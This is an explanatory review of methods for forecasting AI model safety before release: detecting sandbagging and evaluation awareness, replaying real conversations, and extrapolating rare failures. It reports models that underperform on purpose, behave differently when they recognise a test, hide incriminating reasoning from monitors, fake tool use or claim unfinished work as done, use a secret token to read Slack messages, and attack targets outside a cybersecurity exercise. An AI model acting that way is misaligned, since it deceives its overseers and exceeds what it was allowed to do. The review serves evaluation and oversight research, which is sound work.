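Detectors that read a model's internal activity vary in accuracy between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

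Weak elicitation and sandbagging both make a capability profile too low, so they can use up a safety margin without anyone noticing. If a model's true level in planning is 4.5 but testing puts it at 3, an apparent margin of two levels is only half a level.

A profile could help expose some sandbagging. If a model's levels on ordinary tasks predict a 70% success rate on a set of hacking exercises and it solves 10%, the testers should find out why before they conclude that it can't hack. This check would miss a model that underperforms on everything, because its profile would be consistently low. If doubts remain, a developer can add safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, after testing could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

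### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that an interaction is a test and not real use. Some definitions also include a change in behaviour, but separating recognition from behaviour is useful. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it, and a model can do the first without the other two.

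Developers usually measure awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why this gives only a lower bound. They cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
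|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Awareness of being tested appears to have fallen by about four-fifths when measured only by unprompted remarks, but to have more than tripled when measured by answers to the direct question. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not have recognised it earlier.

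Examining a model's internal activity can't yet establish whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But this internal signal had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned a test, partly because the models did so in at most 6.1% of responses, even counting ambiguous remarks.

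Telling two kinds of prompt apart is also easier than telling whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict which answers would contain the symbol. The model mostly reacted to obvious exam questions, marking 99.7% of its answers to MMLU but only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and subtler recognition may be even harder to detect.

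### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a pattern in a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on another Claude model. According to a passage from its report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one pattern moderately increased misbehaviour, while other awareness patterns and random ones had much smaller effects. A study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, summarised in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, found that newer open-weight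 models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

Other results are weaker or less consistent. Donnelly and colleagues' review includes a steering study in which the effect differed in both size and direction between models. It also includes a 2026 study in which Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

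Part of the disagreement may come from grouping different kinds of eval-awareness together. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning that treats a prompt as a safety test from reasoning that treats it as a capability test, and links the second kind to compliance. A model may refuse if it reasons that the examiner is looking for a refusal, but help if it reasons that the examiner is looking for skill. If both happen, the effects could partly cancel in the average.

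A model that doesn't mention being tested may still behave differently during tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. The difference remained even in responses with no detectable mention of a test. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the study shows that models can adapt to tests without mentioning them, but not how common this is.

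A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 800 of 1,000 test runs, the testers see 8 + 10 = 18 cases, a rate of 1.8%. If it almost never suspects a test in real use, the true rate there will be close to 5%. The testers could discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but if it mentions only half of the tests it recognises, 600 runs remain with 4 + 10 = 14 cases, and the estimate rises only to 2.3%.

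When a model recognises that it is being tested, forecasts of harm will usually be too low, as here, but they could be too high if the model complies more when it suspects a capability test. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internals to keep up. They could then suppress the internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested, repeat the tests, and base the forecast on whichever rate of misbehaviour is higher. But steering a model in this way can damage it. At some strengths, steering made one of Heidari and colleagues' models return empty responses. Evaluators should therefore compare the result with the effect of suppressing random patterns, as Anthropic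 did.

The other partial correction is to make tests more realistic. An interpretability study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used a method that describes a model's internal activity in words. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in tests than in real traffic, and rewriting the test inputs to be more realistic reduced them. Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model recognised, so a drop in measured awareness may overstate the improvement. Prompts from real users at least avoid the clues that test writers leave in their own.

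## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

Tests written in advance provide little information about what users will ask of a released model, but a company that already runs a chatbot can get that information from its records. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation. It takes the openings of past conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies.

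Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Unlike a capability profile, the method requires no description of the tasks or the model's abilities. Its forecast is an average over a realistic mix of tasks rather than a benchmark's mix. The method relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one.

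### The five steps

Suppose a company plans to replace model Y with model X.

1. Sample. The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. Replay. X writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Audit. An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
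4. Freeze and estimate. The company adds any new kinds to its list and settles on a grader for each one, which is a fixed set of instructions for another model that marks the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check. After release, the same graders mark X's replies to real users, and the company compares the two rates.

For example, GPT-5.4 wrote replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, and the grader for hateful content flagged about 25 in every 100,000. The rate in GPT-5.2's own traffic had been about 18, so the forecast was for an increase. The rate did increase after release, but to 39, which was higher than forecast.

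The replay covers a single reply. In real use, X would also have written the earlier replies in the conversation, and the user would have reacted to them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' software built on OpenAI's models. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary ChatGPT use, which is only part of any model's deployment.

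### What OpenAI fixed in advance

On 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of misaligned behaviour, such as the model inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work it had not done. OpenAI also registered the measurement period (7 to 21 days after release), the scoring rule and the statistical tests.

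The team revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 was already in use, making the replay more realistic and registering new numbers on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the changes could not have been tailored to them. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method. The forecasts for the earlier releases were all retrospective.

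Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

Models fail more often on prompts chosen for their difficulty than they do in real use. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe response to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but the grader flagged about 0.11% of its replies in real conversations for such content. To turn the test results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate. They fitted each line to data from only three earlier models.

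### Forecasting the direction of change

Developers usually want to know first whether a problem will get better or worse. Across three model changes and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

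Much of the gap between 12 and 7 comes from extremism. Every model passed all the challenging prompts in that category, so Challenging Prompts could never predict a change there, which accounts for three of its six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Neither did much better than chance, though misjudging a small change usually matters less.

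### Forecasting the rates themselves

The simulation's median error was modest, at a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 cases per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

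The registered tests are more demanding. They score a forecast p against the real frequency f with

L = −[f × ln(p) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)],

where a lower score is better. The table shows the p-values at each stage. A p-value here is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good.

| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
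|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, with a more realistic replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April, with the two mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never showed a significant advantage over assuming that nothing would change. In the final analysis it scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but Williams and colleagues say the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

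A few common behaviours largely determine these averages. When rates are this low, the difference in score between a forecast p and a rival forecast q is close to f × ln(q/p) + p − q, where f is the real rate. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 stated as fact something its reasoning had treated as untrue. The simulation had forecast 127 and GPT-5.2's rate was 268, so the simulation loses to a forecast based on the old rate by about 99 points (in units of one per 100,000). For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198, the real rate was 207 and the old rate was only 65, so the simulation wins by about 97 points. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but it loses only about 56 points there because the behaviour is rarer.

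The simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is automatic, since the old rate is a good estimate when little changes. A developer also can't know before release which group a behaviour belongs to. The results support using the simulation to warn of large changes, but give little reason to prefer it to last month's figures for estimating an ordinary rate.

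### Why calculator hacking went wrong

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit, later applied to a simulation of that release, would have found it before any user did. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the four releases, so they had no other known case on which to test the audit.

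The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the same behaviour. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The rate had roughly tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, while the simulation had forecast a large drop.

An error like this can come from an unrealistic replay or from a change in what people say to the model. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations, with GPT-5.4 writing the replies again. This gives

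real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations).

The first factor measures the effect of the replay environment, because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides of the comparison. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations. Suppose the real rate is 40, the replay of new conversations gives 20, and the replay of old ones gives 25. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the change in conversations makes it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6.

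With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, and they have since fixed this.

That makes the result more encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and were used in the same product. The split shows that conversations changed little between those two models, and they could change much more when a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

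Conversations also change while a model is in use. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although some of that variation came from OpenAI's adjustments to the product. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from December and January to predict behaviour in mid-March, and the researchers now think more recent conversations would have been better.

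### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues used three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Standard evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

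The standard evaluations were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The first measure is the most reassuring because it doesn't depend on the model mentioning a test. A model that can't identify replays when asked directly probably isn't recognising them without saying so either. OpenAI points out that many of its standard tests already use real prompts and so avoid the problem. The low recognition rates are therefore an advantage over artificial tests, but not necessarily over Challenging Prompts.

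### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because the agent's next step depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Developers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5.4, invent the response to each tool call. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The tool simulator had four aids:

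- The record of the original task. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any failure of the service.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a task with the simulated one and picked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

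Passing this test doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because a stronger judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. A better check is to replay GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. The rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". However, the researchers could only use tasks for which they had the full state of the code. The original record also helps less when the new model approaches a task differently from the old one, which matters because models that behave in new ways are the ones that most need forecasting.

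### A public substitute for private conversations

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot run or check this kind of forecast. The obvious substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better. This is respectable for conversations that were two or three years old, and an outside evaluator could use such forecasts to tell common problems from rare ones. The forecasts are too imprecise to verify a developer's claim that some rate has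 fallen by a third.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in deployment, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks. The post reports that their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. It also gives an average error factor of 3.6 for eight kinds of misalignment that include these six, so the larger figure probably reflects a few extreme misses. Most WildChat conversations are short. Two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

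When the grader saw only the replies and tool calls, as an outside evaluator usually would, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because signs of uncertainty appear in the model's reasoning.

A public collection of conversations allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned reply. Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, had also assessed 11 of the models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations,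 or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking provides much evidence about rare and serious harm. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's own models, and although another OpenAI model produced nearly the same ranking, it could share that preference.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since made deployment simulation part of its release process. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares simulations of the new and old models, whereas the earlier method compared a simulation of the new model with the old model's real traffic. If an unrealistic replay halves every count in both simulations, the halving cancels out and the forecast of the relative change is still right.

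On that basis, OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, a 40% fall in bad responses about mental health, and a fall of about 30% in false claims of finished work. These changes passed a significance test at the 10% level, with no correction for testing many categories at once. About one in ten unchanged categories would pass by chance, so the smaller changes may be noise.

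The replay had become more faithful. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But the company had changed the method too much to fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. The fifth step, which makes the method accountable, was therefore missing for that release. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the comparison without access to the traffic.

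The forecast for OpenAI's own coding work has some support. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw similar-sized increases when it monitored staff use of the model. But the replayed tasks came partly from staff use of a nearly finished version of the same model, so this was an easier test than predicting the behaviour of a model nobody had used.

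OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's endings and 34 of Astra's as seriously misaligned, a fall of 53%. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. In one of the flagged Astra cases, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

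Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to how often a judge comparing real and simulated endings picked Astra's simulated one, which was 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so that figure measures how well Sol can spot a simulation, not how well Astra can. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning suggested awareness of a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the whole improvement came from Astra behaving well because it recognised a test, though Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

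### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Graders detect misaligned behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and this may become the method's most serious weakness. A false statement is a lie only if the model has some indication that it is false, and often the only evidence of that is in the reasoning.

OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, better at controlling what its reasoning shows, and able to do more without writing any reasoning at all. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. This problem is probably smaller for destructive actions than for deception or deliberately poor work, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can often catch destructive actions from the actions themselves. The problem would also be hard to notice in the fifth step, because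 if the same grader misses the same behaviour before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate will agree even though both are too low.

### Uses that old conversations don't contain

People give a stronger model new kinds of work, which a replay of last month's conversations doesn't include. Suppose a model causes harm in one in 100,000 conversations of the kind its predecessor had. After release, 2% of its conversations involve week-long projects that nobody would have given the predecessor, and it causes harm in one in 1,000 of these. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100, or about 3 per 100,000. A developer replaying old conversations would forecast 1 per 100,000, however many it replayed.

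Astra can behave very differently in unusual settings. In tests summarised in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave it very hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure whether it would do the same in reality. The 12% rate is compatible with serious flags in 0.06% of ordinary coding tasks, because staff rarely give a coding agent anything like these challenges.

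In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing one model's internal deployment after a series of incidents and building new tests from the failures. It argues that evaluations are most useful when they match real tasks in both length and type.

Staged release is a partial remedy, because the developer can add the first users' conversations to the replay before giving more people access. OpenAI did something similar when it used staff conversations with a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability profile might help before anyone has used the model. If the model's planning level has risen from 3 to 4, the developer could give extra weight to old conversations that required level 4 planning, guessing that users will start more conversations of that kind.

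Neither remedy helps with very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million will miss it about nine times out of ten.

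## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Suppose a model causes a serious harm with probability p in each conversation, independently of other conversations. The chance of seeing no harm in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. Williams and colleagues give an example of a failure that deployment simulation would probably miss, in which p is one in ten million and n is a million. The chance of seeing no harm is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%. At that rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would cause the harm about ten times a day after release.

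A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate p at which n conversations would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so a million conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of three failures per million, or 300 a day for the same product. Lowering the bound to one in ten million takes 30 million conversations without a failure, and lowering it to the failure probability of 10⁻⁹ that DeepMind's reviewers mentioned would take three billion.

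These bounds assume the tests are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. In an extreme case, a developer writes 1,000 prompts and makes 1,000 trivial variants of each. If all variants of a prompt succeed or fail together, the million tests count as only 1,000, and the bound is three in 1,000.

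Even when a failure appears in testing, someone has to notice it. Before OpenAI audited GPT-5.4's conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, it assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 replies, it could be confident of finding only behaviours that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A behaviour slightly rarer than that could go undetected and still occur more than 2,800 times in 100 million replies.

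### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Most safety tests collect one reply to each query and record whether it was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour. This chance can be above zero even for a query the model nearly always refuses, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

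The highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. If 999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful reply and another has a 1% chance, almost all the danger comes from that one. A deployment with a million queries will probably include some that are riskier than any in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Their method has four steps:

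1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can't go above 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher, which is about 1/m for the top score, 2/m for the next, and so on. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
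4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper has ln n − b in the last step, but that doesn't follow from its own line and must be a slip.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value approaches one of three patterns as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 3 straight for high scores. The theory doesn't guarantee that language models follow this pattern, or that a test of 1,000 queries reaches far enough into the tail for the pattern to apply.

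For example, suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5. In this case, each tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by 1.5:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test with one reply per query would almost certainly have found no harmful replies. The same line also forecasts how many queries exceed a given level of risk. Here, about one query in 51,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing the harm.

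A third forecast is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one reply. If pᵢ is the chance that query i gets a harmful reply, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-50,000 chance of a harmful reply, it is 86%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small random samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main experiment,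 72% were that accurate.

The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it relies on their average and spread instead of on the highest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| What the researchers forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level of risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
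| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that it made little practical difference. The tail method also underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and for safety it is better to overestimate a risk than to underestimate it.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The method's typical error was a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing riskier than the test. In cases where no test query had reached a 50% chance of a harmful reply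 but a later one did, the method predicted this three-quarters of the time.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average forecast error for the riskiest prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But on questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

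The longest of these forecasts covered nearly a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### When deployed queries differ from tested ones

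The method assumes that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same generated set. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that the pattern may therefore reflect variation among the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's replies. If so, a different set of prompts could have a different tail.

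In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real toxic prompts from the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The test covered one narrow behaviour in open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, but it is a reason to be wary of results from generated queries.

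A forecast that extends a straight line through the ten highest test scores can fail if the tail curves, or if the test happens to leave out a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a new type of attack. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a million deployed queries will contain about 20. If the test includes none, all ten scores come from ordinary queries, and the line forecasts only how risky ordinary queries can get. A better curve wouldn't help unless the model's response to ordinary queries provided some information about its response to the attack.

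Adaptive users cause a similar problem, because they don't choose queries at random. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer can allow for people who try many wordings by forecasting for a larger number of queries, but it is harder to allow for people sharing what works. If an attack that would have appeared once in 100 million queries spreads online and thousands of people copy it, its frequency in the test no longer predicts its frequency in deployment.

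Angell and colleagues also report that their method reliably forecasts the worst case on unseen queries. But they split the rewordings at random between the test set and the "deployment" set, so nearly every request appeared in both. The result shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can handle new requests.

New tools can change the risk of every query. A request to tidy up files is harmless when sent to a chatbot that can only write text, but could lead an agent with access to a company's servers to delete something important. Rerunning old queries with the new tools helps only partly because, as with deployment simulation, the old queries don't include the new kinds of request. Zhao recommends specifying which users and conditions each reliability claim covers, and reassessing the claim when the service or its use changes.

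Jones and colleagues suggest collecting queries from a small beta test and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The highest value so far would show how close the model had come to a failure, and the developer could refit the line as new kinds of query arrived. This would catch gradual changes in use, but it might be too slow to catch an attack that spreads in a day.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. With toxic prompts and a gentler form of training, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. The training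 needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Sampling where failures are likely

A developer can also search for failures directly by testing risky queries more often than they occur in real use. The number of failures found this way doesn't show how often users will encounter them. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

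Stratified sampling corrects for the extra testing. Suppose 1% of conversations concern chemistry, and the developer tests 500,000 of those and 500,000 others. It finds 50 failures in the chemistry conversations and none in the rest. The estimated overall rate is

0.01 × (50 / 500,000) + 0.99 × 0 = 1 in a million.

A random sample of a million conversations would have contained one such failure on average, and none 37% of the time, so the estimate for chemistry is much better than random sampling could provide. But the sample of other conversations contained no failures, which is still compatible with a rate of six in a million among them, six times the overall estimate. Stratified sampling helps most when the developer has good reason to think failures outside the risky group are very rare.

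Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual queries or replies. Let p(x) be the probability of reply x from the original model, q(x) its probability from a modified model that misbehaves more often, and h(x) a judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With k replies drawn from the modified model, the estimate is

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k replies.

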